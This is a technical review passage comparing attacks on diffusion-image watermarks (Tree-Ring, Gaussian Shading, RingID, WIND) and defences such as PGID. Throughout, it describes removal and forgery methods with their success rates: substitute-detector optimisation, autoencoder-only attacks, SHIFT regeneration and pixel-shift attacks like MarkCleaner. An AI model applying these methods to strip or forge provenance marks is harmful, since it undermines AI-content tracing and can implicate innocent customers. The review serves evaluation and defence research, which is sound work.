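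Müller and colleagues also forged marks from a single marked picture. In one variant, they altered a photograph until its inverted noise approached that of the marked picture. After 150 steps, the detectors accepted at least 95% of the Gaussian Shading forgeries on all four models. They accepted at least 84% of the Tree-Ring forgeries on three models, but only 23% on FLUX.1. The other variant used the estimated noise to generate a new picture from any prompt. With Gaussian Shading, either kind of forgery can be traced to an innocent customer. A stricter threshold does not help, because many forgeries score as well as genuine marked pictures do after ordinary editing.

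Tree-Ring marks were hardest to forge and easiest to remove on FLUX.1. Müller and colleagues think this is because its autoencoder is very different from that of Stable Diffusion 2.1. Forgery has to produce particular values in the provider's noise estimate, while removal only has to disturb them.

### Attacking the autoencoder alone

Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Forging and Removing Latent-Noise Diffusion Watermarks Using a Single Image*, attacked the watermarks without using a diffusion model. Their attack relies on the fact that the same starting noise can produce many different pictures, depending on the prompt. The detector works without the prompt, so it has to find the same key in all of them. Each key must therefore have a whole region of latents that the detector classifies as marked, and an attacker only has to move the picture's latent out of that region.

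A test for such regions used 1,000 pictures marked with the same key and 1,000 unmarked ones. A linear classifier separated their latents perfectly, but this is weak evidence because a flat boundary can almost always separate 2,000 points in a space of 16,384 dimensions. Moving a latent across the boundary also changed the detector's result, which is better evidence.

Their removal attack changes the pixels so that the autoencoder's latent moves toward the latent of a plain image in the picture's average colour, with a penalty for large changes. Small changes to the pixels can move the latent a long way. Using the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, they removed Tree-Ring from 94–99% of pictures made with versions 1.4 and 2.0, at a PSNR of about 20 decibels. The attack succeeded against Gaussian Shading 11–70% of the time, depending on how much change they allowed. They found RingID and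 WIND harder to attack than Tree-Ring.

Jain and colleagues attribute the difference to how much signal each scheme puts in the noise. Tree-Ring's key takes up little of the noise, whereas the other three schemes add more information so that many keys can be told apart. The stronger signal is harder to remove but easier to forge, since part of it is enough to trigger detection.

The choice of target probably matters too. A plain image is unrelated to the signs in the starting noise, so moving towards it can at best make them random. Gaussian Shading's majority vote still works if somewhat more than half of the signs are right. Müller and colleagues' attack instead pushes the signs towards the wrong value.

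### Training a substitute detector

Lin and Juarez returned to the substitute detector and made it work with public photographs. They had noticed that the rings of Tree-Ring's key are clear in the latent's Fourier transform during the first denoising steps, then fade, but remain partly visible at the centre when the latent is finished. A classifier should find these traces more easily in latents than in pixels.

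One attack used a classifier trained to distinguish 7,000 Tree-Ring pictures, generated with Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 7,000 ImageNet photographs. The model's public autoencoder encoded both sets, and the classifier was trained on the Fourier transforms of the resulting latents. The attack adjusted a picture's latent until the classifier classified it as unmarked, then decoded it. This reduced the real detector's AUC from 0.993 to 0.153 and its TPR at 1% FPR from 0.968 to 0.04. With a classifier trained on pixels, the TPR fell only to 0.49.

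The classifier probably learned more than the difference between generated pictures and photographs, since that alone would hardly have let the attack push the real detector's AUC so far below 0.5. An and colleagues thought their own version failed because its classifier had learned only that difference.

Lin and Juarez describe the loss of quality as very small, with LPIPS changing by only 0.012. However, they measured how far each picture and its attacked version were from a separate ImageNet photograph and took the difference between the two distances, rather than comparing the two versions directly. A picture can change a good deal while staying equally far from an unrelated photograph, so this figure cannot be compared with the LPIPS values of Müller and colleagues.

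The attack depends heavily on having the right autoencoder:

| Attacker's autoencoder | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the provider's | 0.153 | 0.04 |
| SDXL's, a fine-tuned relative | 0.540 | 0.13 |
| 16-channel, different architecture | 0.774 | 0.49 |

The attack was no better with the 16-channel autoencoder than an attack on pixels. A private autoencoder would therefore help, but providers often reuse public ones because training a new one is expensive. Lin and Juarez also suggest rotating keys and limiting how many pictures a customer can make with each, since the classifier needs thousands of examples. They tested only Tree-Ring. Gaussian Shading with fresh nonces should resist this kind of classifier for the same reason it resists averaging.

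### False alarms when marked pictures are rare

Lin and Juarez also criticise researchers for measuring detection by TPR and FPR. A platform cannot judge from these rates alone how far to trust an alarm, because that also depends on what share of the images it checks are watermarked.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 pictures are marked and the detector has a TPR of 97% and an FPR of 1%. It catches 97 of the 100 marked pictures but also flags 99 of the 9,900 unmarked ones, so only about half of its alarms are correct. If attackers had treated all the marked pictures and the TPR were 4%, about 4 in 103 alarms would be correct. Lin and Juarez advise against deploying Tree-Ring. They estimate that even if a tenth of all pictures were marked and nobody attacked them, a detector with reliable alarms would miss about half of the marked ones.

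The example depends on the 1% false positive rate that many studies use. At a rate of one in a million, the detector would almost certainly raise no false alarms among the 9,900 unmarked pictures. Tree-Ring also did much better at that rate in Z. Yang and colleagues' tests than Lin and Juarez's estimate suggests. A platform should choose the stricter threshold, but this will not recover marks that an attacker has removed.

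### Later tests of the single-picture attacks

Three papers from 2026 retested the removal attack of Müller and colleagues, and one of them also retested that of Jain and colleagues. *MarkCleaner* (Kong, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) and *SHIFT* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used the retested attacks as baselines for their own removal attacks, while Duong and colleagues needed attacked pictures to test a defence. The table gives the share of pictures whose watermark was still detected. For Jain and colleagues and for Bao and colleagues, this is 1 minus the success rate they report.

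| Removal attack | Tested by | Tree-Ring | Gaussian Shading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller et al. | Müller and colleagues, 150 steps | 0.00–0.14 | 0.00 |
| Müller et al. | Duong and colleagues, 150 steps | 0.10–0.11 | 0.00 |
| Müller et al. | Bao and colleagues | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Müller et al. | Kong and colleagues, 100 steps | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Jain et al. | Jain and colleagues | 0.01–0.06 | 0.30–0.89 |
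| Jain et al. | Bao and colleagues | 0.01 | 0.96 |

Kong and colleagues found that Gaussian Shading's bit accuracy stayed at 1.0 under Müller and colleagues' attack even though the pictures changed a great deal, which is hard to reconcile with an attack designed to flip signs. They meant to compare all attacks at similar image quality, which could have required a weaker version of this one. But they report a PSNR of 12.8 decibels for it, the lowest of any attack for which they give one and far below the 20 to 23 that Müller and colleagues measured after 100 steps.

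The number of steps cannot explain it either. Duong and colleagues also used Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the provider's model, and after 100 steps they detected 13% of Tree-Ring pictures and no Gaussian Shading pictures, whether the attacker had the same model or version 1.5. Kong and colleagues don't name their substitute model, and they state in their appendix that they excluded the attack, although their results include it. A problem in their set-up seems more likely than a weakness in the attack. They found that the attack took about 72 seconds per picture on a data-centre GPU, against 7 seconds or less for the four other attacks they timed.

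Bao and colleagues' results fit the original ones better. They don't give the settings for either attack, but a somewhat weaker version of Müller and colleagues' attack would account for the 28% of Tree-Ring pictures that were still detected. Their result for Jain and colleagues' attack on Gaussian Shading is close to what Jain and colleagues found when they allowed only small changes. However, Jain and colleagues found RingID and WIND hard to remove, whereas Bao and colleagues report success rates of 95% and 100% for the same attack.

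### Undoing the attack before detection

Duong and colleagues designed PGID to reverse these changes when the provider checks a picture. They treat the attacker's change as noise added to the original latent, and the provider's own diffusion model may be able to remove that noise. PGID needs no training and no change to the watermark.

PGID first inverts the suspect image as usual and records the latent at every step. It then runs several short cycles, each of which adds noise by inversion for a few steps and removes it for slightly more. During each inversion, it pushes the latent away from the recorded path, because the attack's effect builds up along that path. A final full inversion gives the noise estimate that the watermark detector uses.

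In the main tests, on 100 attacked pictures per scheme, PGID restored detection almost completely. After a 150-step attack, it raised the detection rate from 0.11 to 1.00 for Tree-Ring and from 0.00 to 1.00 for Gaussian Shading, whose bit accuracy rose from 0.01 to above 0.99. The results were similar when the provider used PixArt-α, which has a different architecture, although this test had only 30 pictures of each kind and needed different settings.

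PGID has a second mode, with different settings, that detects forgeries. With Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the provider's model, it reduced the share of forgeries that were accepted from nearly 100% to between 2% and 12% for Tree-Ring and at most 14% for Gaussian Shading. It still accepted 96% of genuine Tree-Ring pictures and all genuine Gaussian Shading ones. The provider has to choose the mode, using the first to recheck pictures that the normal detector rejected and the second to check suspicious ones that it accepted.

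Each recheck adds another chance of a false alarm, and 100 unmarked pictures are far too few to confirm an error rate of one in a million. The attackers in the main experiments also used Müller and colleagues' method without adapting it to get around PGID. An attacker who knew about the defence could try to include its cycles in the optimisation. That would take more computing power and might damage the picture further, but the main experiments did not test whether it would work.

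## Regeneration and small geometric shifts, 2023 to 2026

Substitute-model attacks compute a change tailored to each picture. Regeneration attacks instead add random noise to the picture and rebuild it with a generative model. Geometric attacks are simpler still, since they only move the content by a few pixels.

### The early verdict on regeneration

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, proved that regeneration removes any mark that changes a picture only slightly. Suppose that marking moves a picture by at most a distance $\Delta$ (the square root of the summed squared pixel differences), and that the attacker's encoder stretches this distance by at most a factor $L$. The attacker adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the encoded picture and rebuilds it. Any detector with a false positive rate of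 $\epsilon_1$ must then miss at least this share of marked pictures:

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\epsilon_1)-\frac{L\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The noise turns the marked and unmarked versions into two overlapping Gaussian distributions, and no later processing can reduce the overlap. If $\sigma$ equals $L\Delta$, a detector with 1% false alarms catches at most 9% of marked pictures. If $\sigma$ is only a fifth of $L\Delta$, the limit is 99.6%, too high to hinder detection. The theorem holds even for a detector that knows both versions of the picture. Real detectors know less, and they caught fewer marked pictures than the limit allows.

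Tree-Ring falls outside this guarantee because its $\Delta$ is so large. Zhao and colleagues measured a PSNR of 39.4 decibels between photographs and their copies marked with DwtDctSvd, an overlay method. Pei Yang and colleagues measured 15.6 decibels between Tree-Ring pictures and their unmarked counterparts, which means the pixel distance is about 15 times as large. If the encoder stretched both distances equally, the same guarantee would take about 15 times as much noise, which would leave little of the picture intact.

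Zhao and colleagues found that Tree-Ring's TPR at 1% FPR on two sets of prompts was still 1.000 and 0.998 after regeneration with a diffusion model, and at least 0.994 after regeneration with either of two compression networks. They recommended that research and industry move towards semantic watermarks. However, their table covers only one diffusion setting, 60 steps of noise, although they had used up to 200 steps against overlay watermarks. After 60 of the 1,000 steps in Stable Diffusion's full schedule, about 94% of the latent's variance still comes from the original picture.

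The 2024 benchmark *WAVES*, by An and colleagues, reached the opposite conclusion after varying the regeneration strength from 40 to 200 steps. They regenerated Stable Diffusion 2.1 images with the older version 1.4 and set the detector to a false positive rate of 0.1%. Tree-Ring's average TPR was 0.61 after one regeneration, 0.51 after two shorter successive ones and 0.44 after four. Even the weakest setting reduced the TPR to below 0.95. Since 40 steps adds less noise than Zhao and colleagues used, the stricter threshold and the different model must account for part of the disagreement.

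Repeating the regeneration removed more marks but did not reduce the quality loss needed to reach a given TPR. On An and colleagues' combined scale of quality loss, bringing the TPR down to 0.7 meant a loss of 0.31 with one pass, 0.33 with two and 0.36 with four.

### SHIFT and fresh noise at every step

Bao and colleagues went much further into the noise schedule. Their attack, SHIFT, encodes the picture and mixes the latent $z_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ up to a chosen step $t$:

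$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

A public diffusion model then removes the noise. After each step the sampler adds a little fresh noise $\xi_t$, which DDIM would not:

$$z_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+\sigma_t\,\xi_t$$

Here $\hat z_0$ is the model's current estimate of the clean latent and $\epsilon_\theta$ is its noise prediction. With $\sigma_t=0$ the update is ordinary DDIM. The attack needs no key, prompt or optimisation.

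SHIFT removed 98% of Tree-Ring marks and 97% of Gaussian Shading marks, but both required at least half of the noise schedule. At that depth, only about 28% of the latent's variance still comes from the original. SHIFT needed 30% of the schedule to remove RingID marks. It needed 15% or less for Gunn and colleagues' pseudorandom code (PRC), WIND, Lee and Cho's symmetric version of Tree-Ring, and SEAL, which ties the mark to the picture's content. PRC and WIND are among the proposed remedies for averaging, so an operator who adopts them for that purpose may become more vulnerable to SHIFT.

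This ranking is uncertain. Bao and colleagues do not give the false positive rates at which they measured success, and a stricter threshold makes any mark easier to remove. WIND's low position is surprising because its detector can compare all 16,384 noise values at once. Unrelated arrays have a chance similarity of only about 0.008, so even a badly damaged match should be detectable. The attack may have erased only WIND's group pattern. Kong and colleagues also found Lee and Cho's symmetric marks harder to remove by regeneration than Tree-Ring, while Bao and colleagues found them easier.

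### What the proof establishes

Bao and colleagues offer a proof that SHIFT cuts the link between the original starting noise and the noise a detector recovers. It uses the Wasserstein distance $W_2$, which measures how far one has to move the samples of one distribution to turn it into another. The proof compares the actual pairs of original and recovered noise with pairs that have no connection, and bounds the distance between them:

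$$W_2\le 2\,L_Q\,C_t\,\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t\,\mathbb{E}\lVert z_0\rVert^2}$$

The Lipschitz constants $C_t$ and $L_Q$ are limits on how much a process can magnify a difference between two inputs. $C_t$ covers the denoising steps, and $L_Q$ covers decoding, re-encoding and inversion. A small bound would mean the recovered noise is nearly independent of the original.

The bound never drops below $2L_Q\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert z_0\rVert^2}$, however much noise the attacker adds. Bao and colleagues say that whether it shrinks with more noise depends on the model, because $\bar\alpha_t$ falls while $C_t$ generally grows. But under their own definitions, each denoising step contributes a factor of at least $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}/\bar\alpha_t}$ to $C_t$. $C_t$ is therefore at least $1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, which cancels the $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ in the bound.

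That minimum is too high for the theorem to rule out a complete failure of the attack. Inversion turns unrelated pictures into unrelated noise arrays, so $L_Q$ must be large enough to spread their latents that far apart. For a latent with $d=16{,}384$ values, this makes the bound at least $2\sqrt{d}=256$. If the attack failed completely and the detector recovered the original noise exactly, the Wasserstein distance would be only $\sqrt{(4-2\sqrt2)\,d}$, or about 139.

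The proof also does not show that deterministic regeneration must fail. It compares two runs with the same fresh noise, which cancels, so the argument also works with $\sigma_t=0$. Bao and colleagues argue separately that a deterministic sampler can preserve traces of the original latent. This is true, but SHIFT starts from the same partly noised latent and must also preserve much of it to avoid changing the picture.

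The SHIFT experiments do not isolate the effect of fresh noise either, because none of them ran SHIFT without it. The SHIFT paper cites the near-perfect detection in Zhao and colleagues' table as evidence against deterministic samplers, but that test used 6% of the noise schedule, while SHIFT used at least 50% on the same watermark. Kong and colleagues regenerated images with DDIM, which removed every Tree-Ring mark but no Gaussian Shading marks.

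The best evidence for SHIFT is that, at 70% of the schedule, the recovered noise values differed from the originals by 1.31 to 1.34 (root mean square) for all nine watermarks. Bao and colleagues call this indistinguishable from a random draw, but independent standard Gaussian values would differ by 1.41. The gap could mean that a correlation of 0.10 to 0.14 remains, or just that inversion returns noise with too little variance.

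### Whether the same picture survives

SHIFT's main quality table lists an FID of 73.5 for its attack, compared with 106.8 for Müller and colleagues' attack and 96.4 for Jain and colleagues', and a slightly better CLIP score than either. Neither metric compares an image before and after the attack, so an attacker who discarded the image and generated a new one from the same prompt could score well on both.

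Bao and colleagues define the attacker's goal using perceptual distance, such as LPIPS, but they report neither LPIPS nor PSNR. Their appendix shows image pairs with the same subject, colours and composition at half the schedule. For Tree-Ring at 60%, they acknowledge slight changes in fine detail. These examples suggest that the scene usually survives, but they can't show how often a face or a line of text changes. The appendix also reports that PRC is removed at 30% of the schedule, twice the depth in the main table.

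### Why a small displacement disturbs the key

Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025), in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*, attacked a variant of Tree-Ring by shifting pictures 7 pixels horizontally, which keeps nearly all of their content. Half of the 300 pictures in that part of the contest carried this watermark and half carried another. The detector, set to a 0.1% false alarm rate, still flagged 3.7% of the 300, about 11 pictures. Even if all 11 carried the Tree-Ring variant, the shift had removed the watermark from about 93% of its 150 pictures.

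The Fourier shift theorem helps explain this. The phase of a Fourier coefficient records where the crests of its wave lie. In an array $N$ cells wide, the wave with frequency $u$ repeats every $N/u$ cells, so moving it by $s$ cells turns its phase by $us/N$ of a full circle. In two dimensions:

$$Z'_{u,v}=Z_{u,v}\;e^{-2\pi i\,(u s_x+v s_y)/N}$$

Changing a coefficient's phase leaves its magnitude the same, but Tree-Ring's detector compares complex numbers, so phase matters. If a coefficient exactly matched its key value $k$, turning it by an angle $\varphi$ puts it at a distance of $2|k|\,|\sin(\varphi/2)|$ from $k$.

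Stable Diffusion's autoencoder maps 8 pixels along each axis to one latent cell, so a 7-pixel shift is $s=0.875$ latent cells, with $N=64$. At the edge of Tree-Ring's circle, where the frequency is 10, this turns the phase by 49 degrees. A typical coefficient inside the circle turns by about 25 degrees, which moves it $0.43|k|$ from the key, whereas an unrelated coefficient of similar size would typically be $1.41|k|$ away. The shift theorem alone therefore predicts that the match weakens but survives. Because 7 pixels is not a whole number of cells, the autoencoder also samples the picture at new positions, so the latent is not an exact shifted copy. Inversion may amplify the difference.

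Kong and colleagues developed this argument for their attack, MarkCleaner, and present it as a proof that an 8-pixel shift is enough to make detection fail reliably. But their calculation assumes a circle of radius 16 instead of 10, and even then 64% of the signal remains by their formula. More usefully, they measured the effect of a 7-pixel shift combined with a 5-degree rotation across 1,000 pictures, and found that it cut Tree-Ring's TPR at 1% FPR from 100% to 60%. They consider such changes imperceptible, but a 5-degree tilt is easy to see in a picture with a horizon.

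Gaussian Shading should be more sensitive to shifts. Its detector relies on the sign of each individual cell, and the cipher makes neighbouring signs independent. After a shift of nearly one cell, the detector compares most signs with those of neighbouring cells, so only about half agree. The majority vote cannot correct this because the shift affects nearly all copies of each bit. In Kong and colleagues' tests, a 20-pixel shift alone reduced the detector's TPR to 0.027.

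### Reconciling this with the 2023 tests

In Wen and colleagues' tests, the rings key kept an AUC above 0.93 under rotation and cropping. An and colleagues, measuring at a false positive rate of 0.1%, found an average true positive rate of only 0.38 for rotations of 9 to 45 degrees and 0.33 for crops. Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of measure.

In Kong and colleagues' table, Tree-Ring's TPR at 1% FPR was 0.000 after a 15-degree rotation, but its accuracy was 0.850. They do not explain what accuracy means for a mark without message bits. *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking* (2026) calculates it as the average of the TPR and the share of unmarked pictures correctly passed, at the best threshold. If Kong and colleagues did the same, an accuracy of 0.850 could mean that some threshold catches 85% of the rotated pictures but wrongly flags 15%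 of unmarked ones.

Implementations of Tree-Ring also differ, and Kong and colleagues evidently tested an unusually fragile one. In their main comparison, its TPR was 0.943 before any attack, compared with 100% in their shift experiment, and strong JPEG compression cut it to 0.083. An and colleagues measured an average TPR of 0.93 over five levels of JPEG compression, even though they used a stricter threshold and one of the levels was harsher than Kong and colleagues' compression.

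One possible reason is that Tree-Ring's detector benefits from more than the key. *Forging Tree-Ring* (2026) cites RingID's finding that part of Tree-Ring's robustness comes from an accidental change in the distribution of the noise. If that change affects magnitudes, it would survive a shift that scrambles the phases, and versions of the code that handle the key differently could lose this added robustness.

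### Four attacks compared

MarkCleaner is a neural network that redraws a picture as many small, soft-edged blobs of colour. During training, its target was a slightly rotated, shifted and rescaled copy of each input, so it learned to displace whatever it redraws. Kong and colleagues compared it with their own reruns of earlier attacks:

- **CtrlRegen+** regenerates the picture with a diffusion model, guided by its layout and content.
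- **UnMarker** crops the picture slightly and then optimises changes to it.
- **NFPA** treats the picture as a video frame and predicts the next one.

The table shows the TPR at 1% FPR, with plain shifts, rotations and DDIM regeneration for comparison. HSQR is one of Lee and Cho's symmetric watermarks. "Aligned" PSNR is measured after undoing any displacement using the original image.

| Attack | Tree-Ring | Gaussian Shading | RingID | HSQR | PSNR | Aligned PSNR |
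|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-pixel shift | 0.000 | 0.027 | 0.013 | 0.057 | – | – |
| 15-degree rotation | 0.000 | 0.007 | 1.000 | 0.060 | – | – |
| DDIM regeneration | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.927 | 1.000 | 18.9 | 18.4 |
| CtrlRegen+ | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 21.5 | 28.5 |
| UnMarker | 0.010 | 1.000 | 0.460 | 0.033 | 14.9 | 29.0 |
| NFPA | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.030 | 0.367 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
| MarkCleaner | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.022 | 16.5 | 25.3 |

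This version of Tree-Ring failed under almost any strong edit, so its column does little to distinguish the attacks. The other columns are more informative. NFPA and MarkCleaner removed Gaussian Shading, while CtrlRegen+ and UnMarker left it intact.

Two of those results are doubtful. Kong and colleagues describe CtrlRegen+ as starting from clean noise, which should have erased the signs of the original latent, yet Gaussian Shading's bit accuracy was 0.999. Their rerun may have kept part of that latent. UnMarker's crop should also have misaligned the signs, as did a plain crop in the same table, which cut Gaussian Shading's TPR to 0.003.

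Kong and colleagues say they adjusted the attacks to produce similar image quality, but aligned PSNR in their table ranges from 18 to 29 decibels. LPIPS stays between 0.61 and 0.64, but it is 0.62 even for unattacked watermarked images, so it cannot measure the damage an attack does. NFPA's aligned PSNR is much lower than its ordinary PSNR, although alignment should raise it, so the two numbers may have been swapped. MarkCleaner's aligned PSNR of 25.3 decibels suggests moderate damage beyond the displacement, less than DDIM regeneration caused but more than CtrlRegen+ or UnMarker. MarkCleaner took 0.18 seconds per image, compared with 2.7 to 6.5 seconds for the other three.

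Displacement accounts for nearly all of MarkCleaner's effect. When Kong and colleagues trained it without displaced targets, the detector found every mark. Against these four semantic watermarks, MarkCleaner is only slightly more effective than a plain 20-pixel shift. Its main advantages are that it also removes several overlay marks that survive shifts, and that it works with a less obvious displacement.

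### Realigning the picture before detection

A plain shift is reversible except at the edges, so a detector could try many small shifts and rotations and keep the best match. Kong and colleagues realigned pictures only to measure quality, and they used the original as a guide, which a detector normally doesn't have. A provider who stores every picture could use the stored copy, but could then recognise the picture without needing a watermark.

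A blind search over shifts of up to 20 pixels in every direction and 11 rotation angles would have to test about 18,500 candidates. Moving the latent by whole cells could replace some of that work, but testing the 64 possible offsets within a cell at each of the 11 angles would still require 704 inversions. That might be acceptable for one disputed picture, but it would be too much computation for every upload to a platform.

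Testing so many candidates also requires a stricter threshold. For Gaussian Shading at one false alarm in a million, the threshold would rise from about 166 matching bits to about 180, which a correctly realigned picture should easily reach. Tree-Ring has much less room for such an increase. The search might also fail against MarkCleaner, which, according to Kong and colleagues, introduces local shifts that no single movement of the whole picture would reverse.

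A mark that doesn't depend on phase would avoid the search. Tree-Ring's zeros key has this property in theory, and it held up best of the three keys against rotation and cropping in Wen and colleagues' tests. But there is only one such key, so it cannot be used to distinguish operators or customers, and a forger would already know it.
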